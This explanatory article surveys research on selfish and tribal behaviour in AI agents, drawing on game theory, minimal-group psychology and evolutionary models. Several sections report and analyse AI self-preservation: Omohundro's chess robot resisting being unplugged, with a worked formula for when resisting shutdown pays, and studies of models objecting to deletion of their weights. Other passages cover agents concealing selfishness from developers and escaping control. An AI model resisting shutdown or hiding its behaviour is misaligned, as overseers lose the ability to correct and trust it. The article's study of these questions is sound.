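# Selfishness and Tribalism in AI Agents

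## What it means for a machine to be selfish or tribal

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Most agents now in use combine a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, with software that lets it send messages, run code or spend money. Each agent acts for a person or organisation, which economists call its principal. Agents increasingly deal with agents that have other principals. Researchers who study these interactions describe some agents as selfish and others as tribal, which means favouring their own group over outsiders. Both words usually describe people, so their meaning for a machine needs explaining.

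As a hypothetical example of selfishness, suppose a firm runs four agents and gives each an allowance of points to exchange for computing time. The agents can contribute points to a common fund that speeds up everyone's work. One agent contributes nothing, uses the fund like the rest, and finishes with the most points. *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) describes a real case of tribalism. Lee put twenty agents into a simulation and assigned each agent one of two meaningless labels, Kappa or Tilon. The agents could compliment, cooperate with, criticise or gossip about one another. They treated agents who shared their label better when the labels appeared in the text the models received, but the difference disappeared when Lee hid the labels.

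Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. They represent how well each player does as a number called the payoff, which may stand for points, money or computing time. The rules of the game set the payoffs, so a player can get a high one without caring about it. The payoff also doesn't always belong to the agent. For example, when a bargaining agent wins a discount for a client, the client keeps the money.

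### Three senses of "selfish"

In the plainest sense, an agent behaves selfishly when it chooses what raises its own payoff and leaves others worse off, whatever led to the choice. The agent that starved the common fund behaved selfishly in this sense, and would have done so even if its instructions had told it to finish with as many points as possible. An observer can identify this kind of selfishness from a log of choices and payoffs.

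To say that the agent has a self-interested motive is a much stronger claim, because it means the agent values its own payoff or survival for its own sake. Philosophers have long debated a sweeping version of this claim about humans, called psychological egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines it as the view that each person has only one ultimate aim, their own welfare. The view allows for kindness as a means to that aim. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades seems to be a counterexample. A defender can reply that the soldier did what he most wanted to do, and so served himself. But if satisfying any preference counts as self-interest, every intentional act is selfish, and the theory no longer distinguishes this soldier from one who pushes somebody else onto the grenade.

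The same mistake is easy to make about machines. Engineers describe many agents as maximising an objective, and a reader who takes this to mean that the agents are selfish has adopted the trivial version of egoism. By that standard, even an agent whose only objective was to give its points away would be selfish. Calling an agent selfish is informative only if it means that the agent has aims about itself, and philosophers disagree about which desires those are, even in humans.

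The same act can come from several motives, so observing it once reveals little about why it was done. A better test is to find a situation in which two motives would lead to different acts and see which act follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the psychologist Daniel Batson did this with people. People help more when they feel strong empathy, which an egoist can explain by saying that they want to end their own distress or escape blame. Batson gave high-empathy subjects an easy way to end the distress without helping, and they helped as much as before. They also helped as much when he let them believe that nobody would find out if they didn't. One possible objection is that the subjects did not believe leaving the room would make them feel better, but the method is sound. With a language model, the rival explanations include obedience to an instruction and imitation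 of its training text, so a test of motive has to vary those as well.

Biologists use a third sense that involves no motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines behaviour as altruistic when it increases other organisms' expected number of offspring and reduces the organism's own. Biologists also call genes "selfish" without implying a motive. *The Evolution of Altruism*, in the same encyclopedia, explains that a gene variant spreads when it changes a body or a behaviour in a way that raises the variant's own share of the next generation. A variant can do that while making its bearer generous. Something comparable could happen among AI models. If customers prefer generous models and developers copy the models that customers prefer, generosity spreads, and whatever produces it is "selfish" in the evolutionary sense, even though the models keep nothing for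 themselves.

### Which self?

Selfish conduct and selfish motive both concern an agent's *own* payoff, so defining either requires deciding what counts as the agent. For a person, the body usually settles this, but a language model has several candidates. The agent could be the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which an operator can copy to thousands of machines. It could be a single running instance, which handles its own conversation, or a whole family of related models from the same developer. It could also be a character that the instructions assign to the model, with a name and a manner of speaking. And since the agent acts for a principal, one might say that only the principal's interests are at stake.

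Philosophers disagree about what the self of a language model would be. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the entity on the other side of a conversation is best understood as a virtual one, bound to the thread of memory that the conversation builds up, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware instance. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, is more reserved. One can describe the model, the conversation with its stored transcript, or the chain of computation that produced a reply, and still not know which of them is the speaker, or whether any is one continuing thing. Loi focuses on character. Readers often recognise a reply as typical of Claude, Anthropic's model series, without having any view about what Claude is. The same character might appear in different systems, and a system's character might change, so a self that consisted of a character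 would not correspond to any one model, conversation or chain of computation.

Whether an agent's act is selfish depends on what counts as its self. Suppose a maintainer proposes to delete every copy of an agent's checkpoint, the saved file of its weights. Processes already running may finish their work, and then a newer model of the same family, with the same objective and equal skill, will take over. The agent refuses, and its principal keeps paying to store the old file. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, point out that deleting a checkpoint destroys a self made of weights, only shrinks a self that is a model family, and takes nothing from a self that is a goal, provided something still pursues the goal. The same reasoning applies to the other candidates for the self.

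| If "I" means | Deletion | The refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All copies of the weights | ends it | is selfish: the agent preserves itself at its principal's expense |
| One running instance | leaves it alone, since it finishes its work first | protects future instances, which are others |
| The model family | removes one member | is selfish in a weak sense at most |
| The assigned character | changes nothing if the newer model takes on the character | is not selfish |
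| The principal | saves it money | is a failure of service |

Hao and Ho also tested whether training can change what a model identifies with. They took five openly available models and trained versions of each on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to and when it ends. They filtered the dialogues so that none expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment. Then they described proposals to end one thing or another and had the models choose. Versions that had learned to identify with their weights rejected deletion of the weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The corresponding increases were 52 points for the running instance, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the trained versions objected less than the originals to losing something they did *not* identify with, so training did not raise resistance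 in general.

In a follow-up, Hao and Ho proposed shutting a deployment down and handing its work to an identical one elsewhere. The weights-trained versions, which had been so protective of the file before, approved in 74 percent of responses, against 47 percent for the original models, because the same weights would go on existing. Seen alone, that approval might have looked selfless. The scenarios were hypothetical and multiple-choice, and no model could act on its answer, so the results are evidence about stated preferences. They also come from a single training run per version. Even so, 1,200 bland dialogues about identity were enough to change which losses a model objected to, which makes it hard to treat any one boundary as the natural one.

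### A game with numbers

Much of the research on selfishness uses the public goods game, which works like the firm's common fund. Four players start with 10 points each and decide how many to put into a pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and splits it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed.

If all four players contribute their 10 points, the pool of 40 doubles to 80 and each player ends with 20. If one player keeps its points while the others contribute, the pool of 30 doubles to 60 and each share is 15, so that player ends with 25 and the others with 15. If no one contributes, each ends with the original 10. Taking a share without contributing is called free-riding. For a player who counts only its own points, free-riding is always the best response, meaning the action that yields the most given what the others do. This is because a player gets back only half a point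 for each point it contributes, whatever the others do. Yet all four end with more when everyone contributes than when no one does, which makes the game a social dilemma.

Free-riding counts as selfish conduct here because the player gains 5 points and each of the others loses 5. It could have several causes. The player may care only about its own points, or it may expect the others to keep theirs and refuse to be the only one who contributes. It may also be following an instruction to score high, or it may have got the arithmetic wrong.

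A formula helps to describe what a player's choices amount to. Let utility be a number that ranks outcomes, so that the player picks the option with the highest utility. Call those who share its group the in-group and everyone else the out-group. Then:

utility = own payoff + *a* × (sum of in-group payoffs) + *b* × (sum of out-group payoffs)

A selfish agent has *a* = *b* = 0. A tribal agent has *a* greater than *b*, so a point for a fellow member counts for more than a point for an outsider. A hostile agent has *b* below 0 and will give something up to leave outsiders worse off. An agent with *a* and *b* equal and positive is benevolent regardless of group. The labels overlap, so an agent with *a* = 0 and *b* = −0.2 counts as both hostile and tribal, even though it would give up nothing to help its own group.

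Now suppose that *m* of the other three players belong to the agent's in-group and that *b* is zero. Paying in one point costs the agent a net half point and gives each in-group partner half a point. The agent's utility changes by −½ + *a* × *m* × ½, which is positive only if *a* exceeds 1/*m*. With three in-group partners, the agent pays in if it values a partner's point at more than a third of its own. The threshold rises to half with two partners and to the full value of its own point with one. An agent with *a* = 0.4 therefore pays in everything when all three partners are in its group, but the same agent free-rides when an outsider replaces one of them.

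An agent that is hostile to outsiders must care more about its partners before it will contribute to the pool. If it gives weight *a* to the payoff of each of its *m* partners and weight *b* to the payoff of each of *n* outsiders, it contributes only when *a* × *m* + *b* × *n* > 1. With one partner, two outsiders and *b* = −0.2, *a* must exceed 1.4. The threshold also depends on the number of players, *N*, and the factor *r* (less than *N*) by which the experimenter multiplies the pool. An agent that is indifferent to outsiders (*b* = 0) contributes when *a* exceeds (*N* − *r*)/(*r* × *m*).

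The formula has the same problem of defining the self, because it begins with "own payoff". Suppose all four players are instances of one model. If the self is the instance, an instance that pays in makes a sacrifice. If the self is all the copies together, its own payoff is the total, which is 80 when everyone pays and 70 when one instance free-rides, so a perfectly selfish agent pays in. The numbers *a* and *b* also summarise an agent's choices, not the reasons for them, so an agent instructed to "help your team" will look tribal even if it values little or nothing.

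### How people treat arbitrary groups

The idea that a label alone might be enough to set *a* above *b* comes from experiments that the psychologist Henri Tajfel ran in Bristol around 1970. The first, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, involved 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15 who already knew one another. The experimenters divided them into groups, supposedly by how they had estimated numbers of dots. Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination* describes a later experiment with 48 boys. The experimenters assigned these boys to groups at random but told them that the groups reflected a taste for the painters Klee or Kandinsky. The boys then divided money among others.

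Tajfel, Billig and colleagues reported in 1971 that the boys favoured their own group, although only a fairly irrelevant classification separated the two groups. In the second series of experiments, the boys paid no significant attention to the division that would have earned everyone the most money in total. They did respond to their own group's profit, but most clearly they tried to make the gap between the groups as wide as possible, even when their own group earned less as a result. An agent that merely valued members of its own group would not do that, so the formula needs a negative *b* to represent this behaviour.

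Psychologists call such a group minimal. Chen and Li (2009), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, brought the idea into economics, where people's own money is at stake. They describe the stricter psychological design, in which a trivial task sorts people at random, group members do not interact, nobody knows who belongs to which group, and choosers have no stake of their own. Someone who divides a fixed sum between an insider and an outsider will favour the insider whenever *a* is greater than *b*, even if *a* is tiny. Tajfel's design could therefore detect favouritism between groups, but not whether anyone would give up their own money to act on it.

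Chen and Li sorted volunteers, mostly students at the University of Michigan, into groups by their taste in paintings, let each group chat online about two more paintings, and had everyone divide tokens between other people. When one recipient was in the volunteer's group and the other was not, the in-group recipient's share was larger by 32 to 38 percent of the total. The volunteers then played two-person games in which their choices affected their own earnings. Chen and Li used these games to estimate how much weight a player puts on the partner's payoff and on their own, with the two weights adding to one. Players who were ahead put a weight of 0.474 on an in-group partner's payoff and 0.323 on an out-group partner's. Dividing each by the weight on the player's own payoff gives an *a* of about 0.90 and a *b* of about 0.48 in the formula above, so these players were tribal but far from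 selfish, even towards out-group partners.

Players who were behind, by contrast, put a weight indistinguishable from zero on an insider's payoff and a slightly negative weight, −0.112, on an outsider's. The same people were therefore generous when winning and mildly hostile when losing, so a single fixed *a* and *b* can only approximate their behavior. The groups had also talked to each other, which makes them more than minimal groups.

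Group labels alone have less effect when cooperation requires a sacrifice. Chen and Li cite an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini that used near-minimal groups in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma, and found no significant difference between cooperation with insiders and with outsiders. The difference appeared once the experimenters made the groups more salient. Kranton and Sanders (2017), in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences*, suggest that group bias could depend more on individual propensities than on the history or nature of the divide. If so, an average gap in how people treat insiders and outsiders may come from a strongly biased minority.

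### Tribe, coalition, coordination

Agents can act as a bloc without favouring one another. For example, six purchasing agents, each working for a different shop, might all stop buying from the same supplier in the same week.

The six agents may be a tribe, a group whose members favour one another over outsiders. Perhaps they share a label that the supplier's agent lacks, and would rather buy from agents with that label even at a higher price. If so, swapping the labels should change which agents they boycott.

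The six agents may be a coalition, which is a set of agents who act together because each expects to gain by it. If they have agreed to hold out for a discount, *a* and *b* can both be zero. Each member stays only as long as it benefits, whereas members of a tribe would accept some loss before leaving. A private offer from the supplier that beats the expected discount ought therefore to break the coalition's agreement.

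Or the agents may only be coordinating. If shops on one street save money by sharing a delivery van, each agent does best by choosing the same supplier as the others. They don't need to agree to act against anyone, and they would have done just as well if all six had chosen the supplier they left.

The six agents may have no connection to one another. They might all run on the same model and have read the same news report about late deliveries. Each would have made the same decision alone, which an experimenter can check by running each one separately. Conformity, where an agent copies behaviour it has observed in others, does require contact, but it doesn't require loyalty to them either.

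The human evidence has the same ambiguity. Tajfel and John Turner held that categorisation by itself produces favouritism. Toshio Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari proposed instead that people are kinder to insiders because they expect insiders to be kinder to them. In their experiment, as Chen and Li recount it, players cooperated more with insiders when both sides chose simultaneously. When players moved first and believed that the partner would respond to their move, the group difference disappeared. They could now earn the partner's cooperation directly, so a shared label was no longer much help in predicting what they would get back. If that explanation is right, part of what looks like tribal feeling in these experiments is closer to an unspoken coalition, whose members favour one another because they expect to benefit.

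## Arguments about where machine self-interest would come from

An AI agent has no hunger and no children, so its selfish behaviour needs a different explanation from an animal's. Writers on AI have proposed four explanations. An agent may protect itself because it can't reach its goal otherwise. Developers and users may keep copying the systems that look after themselves, until such systems are common. The agent may imitate the people whose writing it learned from, or it may serve someone selfish. All four could be true at once, but each implies a different way to stop the behaviour.

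### Self-preservation as a means to a goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. He called the tendencies that cause this "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers counteract them. One of his examples is a robot whose only objective is to win at chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), an article on his website Self-Aware Systems, explains how the robot would reason. It compares the futures its actions could lead to and picks the one with the most expected wins. It can't win games after a roboticist unplugs it, so it prefers actions that keep it running. If it believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, and its objective puts no negative weight on doing so. The same reasoning leads it to guard its hardware, data and other resources.

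In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones because the same few things are useful for almost any purpose. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If he is right, greater intelligence does not by itself give an agent kinder goals.

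When the chess robot resists the roboticist, it behaves selfishly, since it gains wins and he loses control of his machine. But it has no self-interested motive, because it values its survival only as a means to winning. In the utility formula given earlier, its *a* and *b* are both zero because nobody wrote other people's payoffs into its objective.

Whether the robot should resist being unplugged depends heavily on how far ahead its objective extends. Suppose its objective is to win as many games as possible, and it expects *V* more wins if it keeps running. Resistance succeeds with probability *q* and uses up playing time in which the robot would have won *c* games, so resisting is worthwhile when *q* × *V* is greater than *c*. With 1,000 wins still to come, the robot should make an attempt that loses it 2 wins and works one time in a hundred, because 10 is more than 2. If the objective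 covers only the current game and the roboticist means to unplug the robot afterward, *V* is zero and no resistance is worthwhile. Even if the roboticist means to unplug it during the game, *V* can't exceed 1, so a one percent chance of success justifies almost no effort.

The argument therefore applies only to an agent that cares about distant outcomes, understands that a shutdown would prevent them, and can resist it. Designers can also raise *c* by building a penalty for resistance into the objective. *V* falls to zero if an equally good robot takes over and the objective counts the successor's wins. In that case, the agent in the earlier example would have no reason to resist the deletion of its checkpoint.

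It is also unclear how many goals would lead to such behaviour. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to work out what follows if an agent's basic desires are picked at random. The results include a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom had predicted, a bias towards preserving the agent's current desires. This is a weaker claim than that every advanced system would have such drives, and developers don't choose objectives at random.

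In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that fears of AI domination come from confusing two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures, he says, have drives that persist across situations and include an impulse to survive, while a computer program's goals are narrow and short-sighted, and a language model does nothing unless prompted. That is true of a model alone, but operators now run models inside software that keeps prompting them for hours. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay cited the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents worked through a weekend without human intervention. Longer tasks strengthen Omohundro's argument, because *V* grows with the amount of work left. But they give an agent no reason to keep itself running after the task ends unless its objective also covers what happens afterwards.

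### Selection among competing systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selfishness in AI would come from competition between the companies and governments that build and use it. His two premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. If both hold, the most influential agents will probably be selfish even though nobody designed them to be. He uses "selfish" much as biologists do, for behaviour that helps a system's own information spread, often at the expense of others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, uses the word even more broadly. By its definition, even an obedient research assistant could be selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, since humans then have less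 control.

Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI development appears to meet all three. AI agents vary in their goals and abilities. New versions resemble old ones because developers modify existing systems, reuse their training data or imitate a rival's design. Customers adopt some systems more than others.

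Natural selection among AI agents would not necessarily favour selfishness, because selfish variants might spread more slowly than others. Hendrycks expects them to spread faster because the limits companies place on their agents can make those agents less competitive. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous competitor tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The competitor's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and it can also take profitable illegal opportunities. It will tend to perform better, and other companies will copy it.

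The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, shows what this argument depends on. In its simplest form, where copies inherit a trait exactly:

change in the trait's average = (covariance of copying rate and trait) ÷ (average copying rate)

Suppose half of all agents follow the looser rule, and companies make 1.2 copies of each of them for every copy they make of a strict agent. The covariance is 0.05 and the average copying rate is 1.1, so the looser rule's share rises from 50 percent to about 54.5 percent in one round and to about 86 percent after ten. If companies preferred to copy strict agents, the covariance would be negative and the looser rule would become rarer through the same process.

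In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only if selection is blind, with no one choosing which individuals reproduce.

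Boudry and Friederich call AI systems domesticated because humans decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations. Systems that began to reproduce without human supervision would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among such systems would be gravely dangerous. They do not equate domestication with safety, because some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might select AI systems for their ability to kill.

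*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher), makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. But they find the comparison with domestic animals less reassuring. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect human control over them, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, this could make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

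Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess computers have grown far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. The example is weak evidence, because a chess program has no model of who selects it or how. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation.

Müller and colleagues also object that control over copying isn't centralised. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them, and some users will select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people with different aims is still breeding, just as medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central plan. Boudry adds that different aims make it less likely that all lineages converge on one selfish type.

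The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites coding agents and tests the results. Müller and colleagues think it comes close to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that coding tests set by humans largely decide which agents produce offspring. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) separates the question of which successors an AI proposes from the question of which ones run. In its model, humans control only the second. They can reject successors with traits they dislike, provided they recognise those traits.

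So knowing who controls copying is not enough to decide between Hendrycks and his critics. In the example above, suppose developers catch a share *d* of the agents with the looser rule breaking the law, and discard them. The rule still spreads if 1.2 × (1 − *d*) is greater than 1, so developers need to catch more than one in six to reverse the trend. If the looser rule doubled an agent's copies, they would need to catch more than half. A record over several generations of models would help decide the question if it showed how selfishly each model behaved when it could not tell that anyone was testing it, and how widely people copied it. Boudry cites rising scores on tests of whether models behave as intended, but those scores are evidence for domestication only if the tests also detect concealed behaviour.

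In response to the worry about concealment, Boudry and Friederich argue that a system that hides its selfishness from breeders must already be selfish, so concealment can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to anyone who says selection is the only origin of selfishness. But selection could still preserve a selfish tendency that began some other way, for instance in the text a model learned from.

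### Imitation of human text

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in text written by people. That text includes traders who drive hard bargains, employees who guard their jobs and football fans who despise the other team. When a prompt sets up a similar scene, a likely continuation has the model's character act the same way. If the model can use tools, the continuation may be an action, such as refusing another agent's request for computing time. This can happen even if no one rewarded the model for selfishness and the model has no aim that selfishness would serve.

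Boudry explains apparent deception this way. He cites Séb Krier, who works on AI safety at Google. Krier has observed that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would do, and that the same model will declare undying love in a romance novel. Selfishness and group loyalty are at least as common in human writing as deception, so the explanation easily extends to them.

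The imitation hypothesis predicts that models will be selfish in some contexts and generous in others. Human writing is also full of people who share their food with strangers, and a prompt that recalls those scenes should produce generosity. In the utility formula, *a* and *b* should change with the story even when the payoffs stay the same. Almost anything an agent does will resemble something that somebody once wrote, so the hypothesis risks explaining too much. To test it, an experimenter has to say in advance which scene should produce which behaviour. A later section describes experiments with group labels that look for signs that a model's results echo its training text. Developers also train models further with rewards, which may strengthen or suppress what the models picked up by imitation.

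Boudry concludes in *What Does AI Want?* that such behaviour only looks like deception, because a language model has no interests for deception to serve. He writes that deceiving somebody does nothing for a deployed model's future propagation. This is hard to reconcile with his argument elsewhere that laboratories retrain models that seem deceptive. If a model's tendencies are less likely to survive when developers notice them, then hiding them successfully affects which tendencies get passed on.

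Boudry's distinction matters much more for judging an agent's motives than for judging its conduct. An agent that hoards computing time because fictional AIs do so still leaves less for others, and Boudry agrees that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. The distinction would be hard to maintain if an agent played the same self-protective character everywhere, even when nothing in the scene prompted it to.

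### Agents with selfish principals

An agent that presses a supplier for every possible discount may just be acting for a client who wants more money, in which case the self-interest is the client's.

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) models what happens when self-interested people control how AI agents behave. The simulation contains no language models. Each of its 1,024 simulated people, or players, is represented only by a probability of contributing to a public goods game. Players meet in groups of five, each contributor puts 1 point into the pool, and *r* is again the factor that multiplies the pool. Players with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation, and occasional mutations replace a player's probability with a random one. Hintze and Adami replaced different proportions of each player's neighbours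 with AI agents, ran the process for 10,000 generations, and repeated it 100 times.

In one version, each player also had a second probability, which determined how often the agents around it contributed. As both probabilities evolved, players came to make the agents contribute while keeping their own points, unless *r* was high enough to make contributing worthwhile.

Let *r* be 3, and suppose all four neighbours are agents that contribute. A player that keeps its point receives 3 × 4 ÷ 5, or 2.4 points. A player that contributes receives 3 points but gives up 1, which leaves 2. Each agent's contribution gives the player 0.6 points at no loss to the player, whereas the player's own contribution returns 0.6 points but uses up 1. Selection therefore favours generous agents and selfish players until *r* reaches 5, the size of the group. The players' threshold for cooperation is the same without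 any agents, so this policy did not change it in the model, although The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* describes the policy as having backfired.

The result also depends on the assumption that agents' contributions don't come out of the players' own points. Hintze and Adami give the example of a driver who programs an automated car to give way to him at an on-ramp. The automated car has to wait, and the driver loses nothing. If contributions did come out of the players' points, a player would give up 1 point for each one and get back 0.6, and the same selfish players would do better by making their agents contribute nothing. This is also true when an agent spends its principal's own money. A selfish principal can therefore end up with a generous agent or a selfish one, depending on whose resources the agent gives away.

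Hintze and Adami tried two other policies. Forcing all agents to contribute did not make the players more cooperative, but having the agents copy the player did, because a player's contribution then brought others with it. If a share *ρ* of a player's four neighbours are agents, contributing adds an expected 1 + 4*ρ* contributions to the pool, so it benefits the player when *r* exceeds 5 ÷ (1 + 4*ρ*). Replacing half the neighbours with agents lowers this threshold from 5 to about 1.7. Above the threshold, players contribute out of self-interest. The agents copy perfectly in this model, and Hintze and Adami caution that real agents would make errors and that people respond to norms and emotions as well as payoffs.

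A principal's interests can also lead AI agents to favour their own group. Hintze and Adami imagine a carmaker called Edison that programs its self-driving cars to be especially accommodating to other Edison cars, to promote the brand. An observer at a junction would see cars favouring their own kind, but the cause would be the carmaker's marketing.

### Telling the origins apart

The agent described earlier keeps its points while everyone else contributes to the firm's common fund. All four explanations fit a log of its choices, so an experimenter has to change one feature of the situation at a time to tell them apart, much as Batson did in his studies of empathy.

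| Proposed origin | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Means to a goal | Make spare points useless for the agent's task, now and later | The agent gives them up |
| Selection | For several generations, have developers copy the more generous versions | The present agent stays the same; later versions share more |
| Imitation | Keep the payoffs but describe a different kind of scene | The agent follows the new scene |
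| Delegation | Make sharing profitable for the principal | The agent shares |

Some of these changes are hard to make separately. Telling an agent that its principal now gains from sharing also changes the text it reads, so an imitating agent might respond too. One remedy is to keep the story about a ruthless trading firm but make sharing the most profitable choice for that firm. An agent that serves the firm should share, and one that imitates ruthless traders should keep hoarding.

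Goals and delegation are similarly hard to separate, since an agent usually gets its goal from its principal. The difference appears when the principal wants to abandon the task halfway, because an agent that serves the principal stops, while one that values completing the task has a reason to carry on.

If an agent kept its points through every change to its situation, even when this interfered with its task and harmed its principal, self-interest would become a more plausible explanation. An experimenter would still have to rule out that the agent had misunderstood the rules, or that it had picked up the habit in training that rewarded hoarding.

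## Mathematical models of how groups form and compete

Agents can end up in blocs even when none of them values its own group, so individual motives are not enough to explain how groups form. Biologists, economists and physicists study the question with simulated agents far simpler than language models, each made up of a few numbers and a rule for acting on them. The modeller writes every rule, so nobody has to guess at motives. But a model can show only what follows from its rules, and the whole result often depends on a single rule.

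### Helping those who look alike

Groups can form when agents help others who resemble them. *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) simulates 100 agents, each with a tolerance and a tag, which is a visible number between 0 and 1 that means nothing in itself. In each generation, every agent meets three others at random and helps those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. Helping takes 0.1 points from the giver and gives the recipient 1 point. The program then compares each agent with another chosen at random, and the higher scorer leaves an offspring with the same tag and tolerance, apart from occasional mutations. The agents can't return favours because they have no memory and rarely meet the same partner twice.

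Over 30,000 generations, the agents helped in 73.6 percent of meetings. In a typical run, tolerant agents were common at first, and less tolerant ones received more help from them than they gave. The rate of helping fell from about 67 percent to 43 percent within 70 generations. But a few intolerant agents happened to have nearly the same tag, so they helped one another and multiplied until 75 to 80 percent of the population was in their cluster. Mutations then gradually raised tolerance within the cluster. Eventually a less tolerant mutant with a similar tag took the cluster's help, gave little back, and founded the next cluster.

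In the model, agents helped less than 5 percent of the time when they had one or two meetings per generation instead of three, and helping also collapsed when it took 0.6 points from the giver. The model does not require biological reproduction. Riolo and colleagues point out that the same rules describe a fixed population in which each agent copies the tag and tolerance of a more successful one.

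The result depends on the assumption that tolerance can't fall below zero. Two agents with identical tags must therefore help each other, so no agent can take help from its own kind while refusing to give any. Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, objected that this assumption builds in the bias the model should explain. They let agents choose whether to help their own kind.

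The agents live on a 50 by 50 grid whose opposite edges join, so every site has four neighbours. Each agent inherits a tag, which is one of four colours, and two other traits. One trait determines whether it helps neighbours of its own colour, and the other whether it helps neighbours of a different colour. Colour and behaviour are inherited separately, so agents of the same colour can behave differently.

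The grid starts empty, and each period has four steps:

1. A newcomer with random traits arrives.
2. Each pair of neighbours meets, and each agent decides whether to help the other. An agent starts the period with a 12 percent chance of reproducing. Giving help lowers that chance by 1 percentage point, and receiving help raises it by 3.
3. Each agent gets a chance to reproduce, but only if there is an empty site next to it for the offspring. Each trait has a 0.5 percent chance of mutating.
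4. Each agent has a 10 percent chance of dying.

The two behavioural traits allow four strategies. Hammond and Axelrod ran the simulation ten times for 2,000 periods, with these average results:

| Strategy | Helps its own colour | Helps other colours | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | yes | no | about 76% |
| Purely altruistic | yes | yes | about 13% |
| Egoistic | no | no | about 9% |
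| Helps only outsiders | no | yes | about 2% |

Hammond and Axelrod call the most successful strategy contingent altruism, but other researchers usually call it ethnocentrism. If selection had favoured none of the strategies, each would have had a share of about 25 percent. In *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?*, Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev consider the simulation significant because the agents need so little ability. They only compare two colours, although many people suppose that ethnocentrism needs complex social thinking.

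Differences in reproduction at the border between two regions explain most of the result. Suppose ethnocentric blue agents live next to red egoists. A blue agent on the border with two blue neighbours helps both and receives help from both, which raises its chance of reproducing from 12 to 16 percent. The red egoists give and receive nothing, so their chance stays at 12 percent. Blue offspring are therefore more likely to fill empty sites between the regions.

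A blue egoist in the middle of the blue region would have an even better chance of reproducing, at 24 percent with four helpful neighbours, compared with 20 percent for an ethnocentric agent in the same position. Egoists multiply quickly, but as they spread they become one another's neighbours and stop receiving help. Ethnocentric agents of another colour then take over their territory, so an egoist has more children than an ethnocentric agent but fewer grandchildren.

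### Why the offspring have to live nearby

When Hammond and Axelrod kept the colours but let agents meet at random instead of on the grid, only 22 percent of agents helped anyone. With the grid but no colours, 74 percent did. The figure was 89 percent with both and under 5 percent with neither.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published a rule in 1964 that explains why location matters so much. A tendency to help others spreads when

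relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the giver

Relatedness in this rule needn't refer to a family tree. It measures how much likelier the recipients of help are than the average agent to carry the same helping trait:

relatedness = (share of recipients with the trait − share of the population with it) ÷ (1 − share of the population with it)

Suppose half the population carries the trait, and so do 70 percent of those who receive help. Relatedness is then 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, relatedness times benefit is 1.2. This is greater than the cost, so by Hamilton's rule helping spreads. If agents help random members of the population, only half the recipients carry the trait, so relatedness is zero and helping dies out however large the benefit is.

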